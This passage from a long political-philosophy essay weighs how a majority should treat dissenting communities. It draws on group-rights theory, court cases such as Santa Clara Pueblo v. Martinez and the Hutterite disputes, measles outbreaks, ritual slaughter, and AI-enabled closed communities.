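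People could still free-ride on shared goods even if a machine could read their minds. Someone who expected others to organise a contract to fund a shared good could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about it. The organisers would then leave them out, and they would get the good for free. Organisers could promise to include everyone who had ever cared, but they would need to know the history of everyone's values, and people might alter themselves before the organisers made the promise. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore tentatively favour keeping governments that can tax people for shared goods.

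This is a problem for conscientious objectors. Someone who honestly thinks the shared good is worthless and someone who wants it for free will both say that they don't value it and shouldn't have to contribute. A test of sincerity can't separate them if the free-rider has made the claim true. Yet exempting only the sincere objectors has a small effect. If the government exempts 2% of the million people, everyone else still gets 980 instead of 1,000, and contributors do better than they would alone as long as there are more than 1,000 of them. The losses become large only if the exemption attracts imitators.

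A substitute contribution could separate objectors from free-riders without anyone having to test their sincerity. Suppose the normal contribution is 1, and objectors must instead pay 1.1 towards some other shared good. Free-riders would pay more by claiming to object, and they would gain nothing by changing their values. Objectors would accept the extra 0.1 if they minded it less than contributing to the verdict against their consciences. The substitute is still compulsory, but objectors don't have to pay for something they think is wrong.

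The substitute must be a real burden to a free-rider, which Swiss civilian service apparently was not for many of the men who chose it. A list of permitted causes would have to leave out those that mainly benefit the person who pays. This would be awkward for the forty monks, who might think their own prayer is the most valuable thing they could give the universe. The majority would also have to spend as much of its own money on the permitted causes as it would have without the objectors' contributions. If it cut that spending, as the government did with hospitals in the peace-tax example, the objectors would in effect be paying for the verdict. Finally, a surcharge makes people pay for having a conscience, so it should be as small as possible, and poor objectors should pay less than rich ones.

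### Nothing to opt out of

An exemption from paying does little for people who object to the shared good itself. If dissenters dislike the good exactly as much as everyone else likes it, and 980,000 people contribute, each dissenter loses 980 because the good exists, while the exemption saves them a payment of 1.

Courts have faced this difficulty when a government burdens a religion without asking its followers to do anything. In *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), a Native American father believed that the government's use of a social security number for his daughter would harm her spirit. In *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), the Forest Service wanted to build a road through land in northern California that several tribes held sacred. The Supreme Court ruled against the believers in both cases, holding that the Constitution doesn't require a government to run its own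 affairs according to some citizens' religious beliefs. In *Lyng*, it accepted that the road could have devastating effects on the tribes' religious practices.

In *Mahmoud*, the Court distinguished these cases on the ground that schools deal directly and coercively with children. The traditionalists could make the same argument, because someone would have to take their newborns and enhance them. The monks who think the stars are holy could not, because the settlers would leave without forcing them to do anything. People who objected to a verdict to bring back an extinct species or broadcast humanity's location to aliens would be in the same position as the monks.

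Even the enhancement verdict might eventually affect the traditionalists. If enhancement is heritable and 5% of each new generation's ancestry comes from outside the community, less than half of the community's ancestry would still be unenhanced after fourteen generations, or roughly four hundred years. An exemption lets parents refuse a treatment for their own children, but it can't preserve an unenhanced population unless the community also controls whom its members marry.

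The tribes in *Lyng* did keep their sacred land. Congress protected the area in 1990, and nobody built the road. This was possible because Congress could change course and the government had not yet started work there.

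## Self-government and the members of a protected community

A traditionalist community that decides whom its members may marry could stay unenhanced for much longer than one that has only an exemption. But it would be controlling its own members. Some of its daughters will want to marry enhanced men, and some of the forty monks may lose their faith. If the majority promises not to interfere with a community, these people will be under the control of whoever runs it.

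### Protection from outside and control within

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of group rights. An external protection shields a group from the decisions of the wider society, while an internal restriction lets the group limit its own members' liberties. In *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, Kukathas (2002) quotes Kymlicka's rule that liberals should accept certain external protections, where they promote fairness between groups, but reject restrictions on members' right to question and revise traditional practices.

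Both halves of the rule follow from Kymlicka's reasons for valuing culture. People need meaningful options to choose how to live, and he thinks their culture provides them. A majority can erode a minority's culture by outvoting its members or outbidding them for resources, so fairness requires some protection. But valuing a culture because it lets people choose gives no reason to help its leaders stop them from choosing. Monks who have vowed obedience might not value their monastery for the choices it gives them.

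The same right often both protects a community from outsiders and restricts its own members. If the traditionalists may run their own schools, the majority can't teach their children that their parents are backward, but the elders can keep a fifteen-year-old from learning the biology she would need to train as a doctor elsewhere. Common ownership of land works similarly. If no member may sell, rich outsiders can't buy up the community's land field by field, but a member who wants to leave has no land to sell.

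### Julia Martinez and the Hutterites

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe with about 1,200 members on its reservation in New Mexico. Under a 1939 ordinance, the children of men who married outside the tribe were members, but the children of women who did so were not. In 1941 she married a Navajo man. Their children grew up on the reservation, but they had no right to vote in tribal elections, to inherit their mother's home, or to remain on the reservation after her death. Her husband couldn't solve the problem by joining the tribe, because it didn't naturalise anyone.

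Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give people the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge ruled for the tribe, reasoning that "the people of Santa Clara" should decide which traditions to keep because they had to live with the decision. Martinez was also one of those people. The appeals court ruled for her. It thought that a rule treating men and women differently needed a compelling justification, and that this rule had none because it was recent and a poor test of who was culturally Santa Claran.

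In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. It held that the Act let people go to federal court only to challenge their detention by a tribe, and that Congress had set this limit to protect tribal self-government. Martinez could still complain to the tribe's own institutions, but judicial authority at Santa Clara lay with the tribal council, which had passed the ordinance. The Ninth Circuit soon cited the ruling in *Stands over Bull v. Crow Tribe of Indians of Montana* (June 1978), when it dismissed an appeal against another tribe.

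A small tribe has good reason to control who can claim a share of its land, and a federal court that rewrote its membership rules would weaken its defences against a much larger society. But the tribe could have protected itself without treating women differently from men, for example by excluding the children of everyone who married outside the tribe.

The Hutterites are a Christian group whose members own no private property. Several members of a colony in Manitoba joined another church, the Radio Church of God. The colony expelled them, and they claimed a share of what they had helped to build. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsion and ruled that the colony owed them nothing. The law professor Alvin Esau, in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, points out that Hutterites usually live and work in a colony all their lives. Unless the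 colony makes them a gift, those who leave have only the skills they have learned. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented because he thought freedom of religion included the freedom to change one's religion, which the colony's rules made nearly impossible.

Some invented figures help explain the colony's side of the case. Suppose a colony of 100 people has land and machinery worth 10 million. If 20 members left with equal shares, they would take 2 million, and the colony might have to sell a fifth of its farm. A few such departures could ruin it. But if a court instead awarded those 20 members 20,000 each to start a new life, the colony would lose only 4% of its assets.

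Canadian law gave the Hutterites control over their members but denied them protection from their neighbours, which is roughly the reverse of what Kymlicka recommends. Alberta required new colonies to be at least forty miles from existing ones and, according to History of Rights, to get a government board's permission to buy land. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 1969, a year before *Hofer*. The Court treated the law as a matter of land ownership, even if it incidentally affected religion, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Communal Properties Act Case*. Alberta later repealed the law.

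Courts have given Hutterite dissenters some procedural help. When elders expelled Daniel Hofer and several relatives from Lakeside, another Manitoba colony, the family refused to go. The pacifist church then asked a secular court to enforce its decision, a step that Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990) calls unprecedented. The church had invited Hofer to a meeting of its own higher court, but before the meeting date the colony's lawyers told him to leave. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada cancelled the expulsions because the family hadn't received proper notice. The ruling gained the family time but no land. Esau describes how the colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again, and how a Manitoba court upheld the result.

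### Leaving, reforming and dividing power

Kukathas would leave such groups alone. He argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* that a free society can contain associations that don't value freedom, provided their members may leave. He fears a state that tries to reform everyone's way of life more than he fears the elders. Dissenting communities should take that fear seriously after a long reflection, because a majority that had promised not to impose its verdict could break the promise by claiming to rescue the traditionalists' children from their parents.

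The usual objection is that the right to leave can be worth very little. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, agrees with Kukathas that associations may discriminate and restrict speech among their members, but thinks leaving must be a real option. In modern Western countries, this requires at least that everyone gets an education. People who leave also need somewhere to go. In the enhancement example, if the treatment worked only on newborns, the exemption that protected the parents would make it harder for their unenhanced daughter to leave as an adult, because she would enter a society built for people with different minds.

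The right to leave would not have helped Julia Martinez, who wanted the community to accept her children as members. People in her position need some say in how the community works.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin (1997), in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, argued that group rights could leave such people worse off. *Varied Moral World*, by Parekh, restates her argument that many cultures keep women subordinate through practices too subtle for the law to catch, and teach them to accept it. The leaders who speak for a minority are almost always men, so giving power to the group means giving power to them. This is a serious problem for Kymlicka's rule, because a constitution can forbid an elder to imprison a dissenter but can't easily stop a family from teaching a girl that her opinion doesn't count.

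In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Bhabha criticizes Okin for making minority cultures look "monolithic" by relying on criminal trials in which defendants blamed their culture for violence against women. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev argued in 2001 that when a state has oppressed a people, imposing reform on them is a further injustice, often worse than the discrimination it is meant to end. Imposed reform may also harm the women it is supposed to help. His argument is stronger for the Pueblo than for a community that has never been oppressed, but it gives Martinez no remedy.

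In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed dividing authority over a single dispute so that neither the state nor the group controls all of it. A religious court might decide whether a couple is married while a state court divides their property. If the group fails to treat a member fairly on its part of the dispute, she can take that part to the state, and the prospect of losing cases gives the group's leaders a reason to reform. Under this proposal, the tribe at Santa Clara might have kept control of voting and ceremonies while an outside court protected the children's home. In *Hofer*, the church could have decided who was a Hutterite, and a court could have decided what those who left took with them.

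Shachar's plan gives members leverage without making them leave. But it depends on a member being willing to bring a case against people she lives with, and elders might treat anyone who did so as a traitor. Kukathas's followers would add that a state with half the authority will tend to acquire the rest. Some disputes would also be hard to divide, such as whether to enhance a newborn, since the child is either enhanced or not.

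Kymlicka was reluctant to impose liberal rules by force. He thought internal restrictions were unjust, but he compared a self-governing minority to a foreign country, whose bad laws usually don't justify an invasion. He thought outsiders should instead support reformers within the group and offer incentives for change, and use coercion only against gross abuses such as slavery. Okin could fairly reply that this leaves women to live under rules Kymlicka agrees are unjust. The comparison with foreign countries would also be weaker in a long reflection under something like a world government, since no community would be foreign.

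### Children

None of this works well for children, who didn't choose the community and can't leave it. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. A child can't yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, and adults hold them in trust until she can. Parents violate such a right if they close off the choice before she is old enough to make it.

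Taken literally, this is too demanding, because every upbringing rules out some futures. A girl who spends her childhood in one language and one faith will never know how it would have felt to grow up in another, and parents who tried to keep every option open would give her no real experience of any. A more modest version requires only that she reach adulthood able to leave. She would need some general education and the knowledge that other people live differently.

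Parents have a claim too. Many believers consider raising their children in the faith a central religious duty, and a community that can't teach its children won't outlast its current generation. Most parents also know and love their children better than any official does. The Supreme Court gave these claims great weight in the Amish schooling case. But a right to teach children their parents' beliefs is narrower than a right to keep them from hearing any others.

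Both sides of the enhancement dispute can appeal to the child's open future. The majority can argue that an unenhanced child will be shut out of most careers, while the traditionalists can argue that an enhanced child can never choose to have the mind she was born with. Leaving the choice until the child is eighteen would respect both arguments, but only if the treatment still worked then.

### Communities that AI could seal

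Until now, no community has been able to control everything its children hear, though Hutterites come close. ABLawg (2009), a University of Calgary law blog, attributes their survival over almost five centuries partly to their distinctive dress, language and religious schooling, and to their large, remote colonies. Even so, the members in *Hofer* joined a church that spread its message by radio. Another former Hutterite, writing in Truth and Tidings' *Out of Every Kindred, and Tongue, and People, and Nation* (2006), describes how he and others came to believe that people were saved by faith in Christ rather than by living in a colony. They told their neighbours, and the colony expelled them.

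In a 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that advanced AI could close these gaps. To isolate the problem, he assumed that no AI system, person or small group seizes power and that people can live comfortably without jobs. Religious parents who now struggle to find suitable books could have an AI write ten thousand novels as engaging as secular bestsellers. An AI tutor could teach calculus very well without ever mentioning evolution, while another system read every message a child sent and intervened at the first sign of doubt. Closed communities would also give up less by isolating their children, who would no longer need mainstream qualifications to earn a living. If people also stopped ageing, the elders who made the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them a thousand years later.

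Shlegeris imagines a Christian homeschooling group in the year 3000 that still teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. He says many of his friends are more optimistic, because they think people who reflected carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. He replies that most people, if they had to choose, would keep a belief central to their identity and drop the principle of believing what they would if they were better informed. They would switch to another AI if theirs told them their faith was unfounded. He offers no data for this and says he isn't confident that it will happen, but his prediction matches Moorhouse and MacAskill's expectation that many people would accept guidance only from a reflection that left their faith alone.

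The essay also describes a good reason for parents to want these tools. Shlegeris expects the outside world to become much more dangerous, with AI-made media that can capture almost anyone's attention and salesmen or seducers who follow a detailed plan for each victim. The filter that blocks arguments against the community's faith also blocks these manipulators, so it is both an internal restriction and an external protection. Banning it would expose children to the manipulators as well as the arguments.

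People who discussed the essay disagreed about whether to tolerate such communities. One commenter reported that the writer Tim Hua would let the homeschoolers exist, and asked whether he would let them teach falsehoods or only different values. The same commenter suggested that people might try to justify using a powerful AI against groups that lock in false beliefs, much as they might justify using one against a dictatorship. Facts and values would be hard to separate for most religious communities. These homeschoolers, for example, care about the age of the Earth because of what they think it shows about scripture. A guarantee for dissenters would also be nearly worthless if the government could suppress any belief it judged false.

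A narrower limit would protect the right to leave. Parents could filter what children see, but every member would learn at some age that other ways of life exist, and could contact someone outside without the community's AI reading the message. Anyone who left would receive some money and a place to live. Elders might call this missionary work by the majority, and they would be right if the outside contact were as persuasive as Shlegeris fears. The contact should therefore explain how to leave without arguing that anyone ought to. The limit would do little for a woman who had heard about the outside world only from people who described it as hell, though she could at least check whether they were right.

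### Present doctrine or the freedom to change

A community can also change its mind, which raises the question of what the majority promised to protect. *Cultural Success* distinguishes a right to a culture's success from a right to fair treatment in pursuing it, and argues that liberal theory generally gives no good reason to believe in a right to success. If so, the traditionalists are entitled to a fair chance to persuade their grandchildren, but not to a guarantee that their grandchildren will agree.

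Courts have had to settle similar questions when churches split. Esau explains that when a church's documents don't specify the purpose of its property, the traditional rule in English and Canadian law gives it to whoever remains most faithful to the doctrine held when the church acquired it. In principle, a single faithful member could keep the building against everyone else. Esau calls this a frozen trust and asks why the law should assume that donors wanted one. Someone who leaves property to a friend is still leaving it to that friend, even if he changes greatly over the next forty years. Esau suggests that the law instead presume an "organic" trust, which lets a community change its beliefs unless its founders clearly ruled that out.

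A Quaker dispute in Ontario shows how hard it is to apply the older rule. After a revised code of discipline appeared in 1877, a small group of traditionalists fought the progressive majority for a meeting house on land acquired in 1821. The trial judge compared the old and new codes in detail and gave the building to the traditionalists. The appeal court reversed his decision in 1885, partly because the traditionalists had not proved that the change was fundamental. Its chief justice admitted that he could not understand some of the distinctions. One difficulty was that Quakers had always expected new insights, so change was arguably part of the original doctrine.

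Suppose that a century after the enhancement verdict, 60% of the 200 million traditionalists have come to accept enhancement. Under a frozen guarantee, the remaining 80 million would keep all the community's schools and galaxies, and the other 120 million would lose them for changing their minds. If the community instead decided by majority vote, the 80 million who still hold the belief the guarantee was meant to protect would lose everything. The result would also depend heavily on who votes, and at Lakeside only baptised men did.

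Dividing the property in proportion to numbers seems fairer. After a schism split Manitoba's hundred or so colonies almost evenly, the Hutterites eventually did this because their leaders wanted to end the lawsuits. But a rule of division encourages splits, and someone has to distinguish a schism from a few people leaving. Esau admits he has no simple test for this. American courts refused to hear the property claims from the same schism because deciding them would have meant ruling on religion. This approach would also keep the 83% from defining traditionalism for the traditionalists, but it leaves the property with whichever faction already controls it.

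If each parent personally holds the right to refuse enhancement, nobody has to decide which faction is truly traditionalist. The 120 million can enhance their children while the 80 million refuse, and only the schools and the galaxies would have to be divided.

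## Practices that harm outsiders

A parent who refuses enhancement mainly affects one child, who belongs to the community. Other practices affect outsiders, who can't escape the effects by leaving the community. For example, a refusal can spread disease to the neighbours, and a privately held weapon can kill them. Most liberals would say that the promise to leave a community alone doesn't cover practices that harm others. But communities disagree about what counts as harm and who can be harmed.

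### Mill's principle

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that society may use force on people only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He applied this only to adults, so it doesn't settle the dispute over newborns.

Mill didn't count every loss as a harm that justifies force. Someone who wins a job leaves the other applicants worse off, but they had no right to be spared the disappointment. Mill was mainly concerned with damage to interests that ought to be treated as rights. This keeps the principle from forbidding almost everything, but people who disagree about morality usually disagree about rights too. The forty monks believe that the stars are holy and that settlers would desecrate them, while the settlers believe that nobody lives there to be harmed.

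Mill tested his view on the case of the Mormons. He strongly disapproved of polygamy, but he opposed suppressing it in Utah by force, as long as the women married willingly and anyone who was unhappy could leave. The United States government later banned polygamy and prosecuted Mormons who practiced it.

### Distress at what other people do

In 1957 a British committee recommended that Parliament stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, objected in a lecture two years later. He argued that a shared morality holds a society together just as its government does, so a society may use the law to defend both. He would have identified that morality by asking what an ordinary juror found intolerable.

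The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that private homosexuality weakened society, and that a society can change its morality without collapsing. He also distinguished offence at seeing an act from distress at merely knowing that it happens. The law can prevent the offence without banning the act, by requiring that it happen in private, but the distress ends only if the act stops everywhere. Hart thought that if this distress counted as a reason to ban something, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded.

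Parliament followed the committee's advice for England and Wales in 1967, and society survived, though Devlin's supporters could say that it became a different society. Dissenting communities need Hart's argument against the majority, but many of them believe something like Devlin's about themselves, since a monastery, for example, could not last long without a shared morality.

Counting distress would also favour the larger side. Suppose the majority enhanced the children of the 200 million traditionalists, and each traditionalist lost 20 units as a result, for a total of 4 billion. If the 8.3 billion supporters of enhancement each suffered half a unit of distress at the thought of unenhanced children, their 4.15 billion units of distress would outweigh the traditionalists' loss. If the dissenters were forty monks with 20 units each at stake, a ten-millionth of a unit of distress per supporter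 would outweigh their loss.

Distress at a practice can still be a clue that it harms someone. Benjamin Lay was rightly distressed by slavery, but the reason to abolish it was what it did to the slaves. A majority appalled by another community's conduct should likewise have to identify someone the conduct hurts.

### How many people can refuse a vaccine

Vaccination is a useful test because the harm to others is measurable. Let R be the number of people whom one person with measles would infect if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune and everyone mixes at random, each case infects R(1 − v) others. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which means

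v > 1 − 1/R.

Estimates of R for measles usually run from 12 to 18, so the threshold is between about 92% and 94%, and roughly 6% to 8% of people could lack immunity without letting an outbreak grow. Conscientious objectors can't make up that whole share, because it also has to include young babies and people with certain medical conditions. Two doses of the vaccine prevent just over 97% of infections, according to the Texas Department of State Health Services' *Texas announces end of West Texas measles outbreak* (2025), so between 94.5% and 97.4% of people would need both doses to reach the threshold. The remainder would be just about large enough for a community of objectors making up 2% of the population.

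A community that refuses measles vaccination would fit within the margin that herd immunity leaves only if its members lived evenly scattered among everyone else. Suppose 95% of a country's million people are immune, and each case would infect 15 others if nobody were. If the 50,000 people without immunity are scattered, each case infects 0.75 others on average, and one imported case leads to about four cases in total. If they live in their own towns and rarely meet outsiders, each early case infects about 15 people, even though national immunity is still 95%. Religious communities are usually much closer to living apart in this way, because the schools and gatherings that keep a faith alive also bring its unvaccinated children together. Mathis, Raines and colleagues (2025), in *Measles Update*, report that close-knit communities with low coverage accounted for about 90% of American measles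 outbreaks with 50 or more cases between 2001 and 2023.

### West Texas, 2025

A measles outbreak began in Gaines County, Texas, in January 2025, in a Mennonite community where few children were vaccinated, according to *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak*. Across Texas, 93.2% of kindergarteners had received the measles vaccine, which is close to the threshold for herd immunity. In the counties in the outbreak area, the rate ranged from 77.3% to 94.6%, according to Crisp, Milton and colleagues (2026) in *Notes from the Field*. If the lowest rate held for a county's whole population, and each case would infect 15 people if no one were immune, each case there would infect more than three others.

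By the end of February there were 207 confirmed cases, 64 of them in eight other counties. Health officials held 33 vaccination clinics in the region and gave only about 275 doses. Many members of the community told officials that they didn't trust outside institutions and preferred to solve problems among themselves. When Texas declared the outbreak over in August, it had confirmed 762 cases. Ninety-nine people had gone to hospital, and two school-aged children had died.

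Measles also reached New Mexico and Oklahoma, and a visitor to Gaines County took it home to the Mexican state of Chihuahua, where it started another outbreak. Spread beyond the county was likely. In the simulations in *Risk and Spatial Spread of a Measles Outbreak in Texas*, an outbreak that began in Gaines County had a more than 80% chance of setting off local outbreaks in several nearby counties.

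These figures don't show how many of the patients were outsiders, since a patient in the next county may still belong to the same community. Only six of the first 207 patients had a record of any vaccination, and much of the harm evidently fell on the children of people who had refused the vaccine. That is partly harm to members. But babies under six months are too young for the vaccine and depend on their mothers' antibodies and the immunity of everyone around them. Refusing the vaccine can therefore also endanger a neighbour's baby, who had no part in the decision.

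Vaccine refusal in one community also matters more when coverage elsewhere is falling. Coverage among American kindergarteners fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026). In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's status as free of home-grown measles because one strain had circulated for at least twelve months. It counted the twelve months from 20 January 2025, the date of the earliest known symptoms in west Texas. Religious communities can't be to blame for all 5,412 American cases by mid-November 2026, though, since a country with higher immunity could have absorbed more refusals.

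### The Amish schools

New York exempted religious objectors from its school vaccination law until 2019, when it repealed the exemption during the worst American measles outbreak in over 25 years. Three Amish schools kept admitting unvaccinated children, and the state fined them $118,000. The schools and several Amish parents sued.

The Amish plaintiffs in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026) argued that their tiny, isolated community posed less risk than all the children in New York State with medical exemptions from vaccination. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because nearly all the pupils in the Amish schools were unvaccinated, which was the kind of cluster that had worried legislators. The legislators had heard that one exempt child in New York City led to 44 cases, 26 of them among other exempt students. Isolation also had not kept measles, whooping cough and similar diseases out of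 Amish communities.

In December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside an earlier ruling for New York in this case and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud*, the storybook case. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Supreme Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. On 30 June 2026 the appeals court upheld the law again. It held that *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* protect parents against schooling that interferes with a child's religious development, whereas a vaccination rule does not teach children anything. The parents had pointed out that a vaccination is irreversible, while a family can answer an unwelcome lesson at home. The court replied that a heavier burden is not necessarily the same kind of burden.

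The Amish plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* (Wooten, 2026) reported in October that it could reach the Court a second time. In November, the advocacy group Physicians for Informed Consent (2026) filed a brief supporting the families. A West Virginia family who lost a similar case in April has also petitioned the Court, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Perry v. Marteney*. On 3 December the Court refused an emergency request from a father in Maine whose son couldn't enrol in school without vaccinations. Two justices would have granted it, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). The refusal doesn't decide the legal question, so the Amish families may still win.

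An unenhanced child can't infect anyone, so the enhancement example differs from vaccination, though the majority would call both health measures. If unenhanced people merely earned less and needed more public support, the majority's complaint would be about costs shifted onto others, which it could address by changing who pays.

New York also lets parents avoid its vaccine requirement by teaching their children at home. The Amish plaintiffs refuse this option because they believe children must learn in a group. Texas officials used a narrower measure, asking schools to keep children without proof of immunity at home for 21 days after exposure. That may be the better model where it is enough, but it doesn't cover children in unaccredited private schools, who may be most at risk.

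### Animals as victims

Ritual slaughter is a harder case than practices that harm babies, because everyone agrees that a baby can be a victim but the parties disagree about how much an animal's suffering counts. Many Jewish and Muslim authorities require that an animal be uninjured when the slaughterer cuts its throat, so they reject stunning it first. Switzerland's 1893 ban on slaughter without stunning was an early law against the practice.

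In 2017 the Belgian region of Flanders passed a decree that required stunning before slaughter but allowed a reversible, non-lethal method for religious slaughter. Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged it, but in December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law lets member states impose such a rule. The judges accepted that the decree limited religious freedom, but found that it affected only one part of the rite and that believers could still import meat from animals killed without stunning. They also relied on scientific evidence that stunning is the best way to reduce suffering. When the organisations objected that Flanders let hunters kill animals without stunning them, the judges answered that hunting would make no sense if hunters had to stun the animals first.

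In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the Flemish rule and a similar one in Wallonia. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to limit religious practice only for certain purposes, and animal welfare isn't among them. The judges therefore treated animal welfare as part of "public morals", which is one of the permitted purposes.

That wording matters for dissenters. If the law treats the animal as the victim, it rests on Mill's harm principle, and the state has to produce evidence of suffering. If the law protects public morals, its basis is closer to Devlin's, and a majority could use the same reasoning to ban practices that hurt nobody. Treating the animal as the victim also invites scrutiny of how the majority treats animals. If a country tolerates months of misery in factory farms but forbids seconds or minutes of suffering at the end of a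 cow's life, believers have good reason to suspect that concern for the cow isn't its only motive. Still, the cow's suffering is real despite this inconsistency, which the majority could remove by reforming its farms.

### Victims and weapons that nobody can see

The far future could contain victims whose moral status is much more doubtful than a cow's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a danger he calls mind crime. An AI used to predict human behaviour might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were conscious, then make them suffer or delete them once it had made its prediction. A community could also create and harm conscious simulations deliberately, perhaps to re-enact a sacred history, including its massacres.

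In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom explain that such minds could matter enormously because people could copy them cheaply and run them much faster than a human brain, and because some might feel pleasure and pain more intensely than any human. Ten million minds running at a thousand times human speed would live through ten billion years of experience every year, as much as the whole human population in the enhancement example. A small community with enough hardware could therefore contain most of the world's suffering without its neighbours noticing.

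The majority could also be the side at fault. If it wrongly treated digital minds as tools, a community that disagreed would be in Lay's position. That community would want the power to interfere with the majority, which is much more than a right to be left alone.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost everybody behaved well, the few who didn't could destroy cities. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. This change would require much stronger global government and policing able to stop almost anyone before they act. He considers constant surveillance of everyone as one way to make such policing possible, but recognises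 that it could go very badly.

If he is right, no community could have complete privacy, however peaceful its beliefs. But this doesn't justify watching dissenters more closely than anyone else. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of ten billion people contains 10,000 who would. If traditionalists are no more violent than anyone else, only 200 of those 10,000 are traditionalists, and searching every traditionalist home would leave the other 9,800 free to act. Any necessary inspection should apply to the majority too, which would also give the majority a reason to keep it mild.

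### Whether distance makes toleration cheaper

Distance solves some of these problems almost completely. Measles can't cross the space between stars, and a rite in another solar system can offend only people who go looking for it. Abundance helps with disputes over resources. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case where digital minds that make very good use of resources receive 99.99% of everything and humans keep the remaining 0.01%. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing, and in a rich enough civilisation humans would still be far wealthier than today.

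Neither distance nor abundance helps a victim inside the community. Distance makes things worse for a tortured digital mind, since nobody can inspect a computer in a galaxy millions of light-years away or arrive in time to stop the torture. Abundance gives a cruel community more hardware. People who think that one solar system of serious wrongs could spoil an otherwise excellent universe would find toleration harder to accept as the settlements spread. Distance also gives little protection against weapons that can travel. A majority worried about any of this would have to set its conditions before the ships left, perhaps by sending along inspectors or an AI system that could refuse to run certain programs, but this would heavily restrict a community that had done nothing wrong.

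### Groups that would not return the favour

Some communities would abolish everyone else's freedom if they could. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that if a society's tolerance is unlimited, the intolerant will destroy the tolerant, and tolerance with them. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant groups as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often quote him as a reason to silence such groups. He wanted to keep the right to use force in case they refused to argue and told their followers to answer with fists or pistols.

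Rawls reached a similar limit in *A Theory of Justice*. He argued that an intolerant sect has no right to object when others deny it the freedom it would deny them, but that this alone doesn't give them the right to restrict it. They may do so only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. He also hoped that people who lived under fair institutions would gradually come to support those institutions.

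This rule would protect most dissenters after a long reflection. A community with 2% of the population that preached the abolition of every other faith would be unpleasant but not dangerous, unless it had one of the weapons Bostrom describes. The majority might threaten freedom more, since it has the power to act on its intolerance.

A deeper objection is that nobody can justify even this limit to the people it restrains. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong imagines Carl, whose faith tells him to kill infidels and whose upbringing gives him no reason to doubt it. If the state may use force only on grounds that each person could accept, Carl seems to have a veto over the law against murder. Yet Joseph Raz pointed out that restraining people like Carl is one of the main reasons for having a government.

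Gerald Gaus replies by asking what Carl would accept after a reasonable amount of further thought. Many murderous creeds rest on bad science or contradict themselves. The Nazis, for instance, called Jews less than human but also blamed them in a way that makes sense only for human beings. But a clever fanatic may be able to remove the contradictions and keep the conclusion. Quong himself answers that the state owes this kind of justification only to people who already accept freedom, equality and fairness. The state then owes Carl no such justification, but it also stops offering him reasons he could recognise, and a confident majority could dismiss any dissenter on the same grounds.

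It may be better to admit that stopping Carl is permissible even if nothing the state could say would persuade him. But the majority would then lose the standing to treat him as someone who has broken terms he had reason to accept. Adam Smith thought that society must punish people who kill from a mistaken sense of religious duty, but should do so reluctantly. A majority that felt this reluctance would probably be more careful about whom it restrained.

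### Victim, proof and judge

To restrict a community for the sake of outsiders, the majority should at least be able to identify who is harmed, though not necessarily by name. Nobody could have predicted which baby would catch measles from Gaines County, but health officials could trace the virus afterwards. Of the 208 samples they genotyped from Kansas, New Mexico and Texas, 94% had identical sequences in the stretch they compared. Harm to "society" or "public morals" can't be traced to particular people in this way.

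The proof must also be of a kind the community could accept. Rawls thought a state could limit freedom of conscience only on evidence and reasoning that everyone recognises, which rules out appeals to the verdict itself. The amount of proof required should depend on how heavily the restriction burdens the community. Let H be the harm a practice does if its alleged victims can suffer, p the probability that they can, and B the burden of the restriction. The expected harm exceeds the burden when p > B/H. If H is 100, a ban that destroys a central rite and has a burden of 60 requires a probability above 60%, while a requirement with a burden of 2 requires a probability above 2%. Reversible stunning might be that light a burden for a believer who doesn't much mind it.

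This formula is easy to abuse when H can be extremely large. If a private computer could hold a trillion suffering minds, even a tiny probability that one does would justify searching every computer in the community. The majority should have to show that its estimate rests on evidence about the particular machines it wants to search, and accept the same searches of its own computers.

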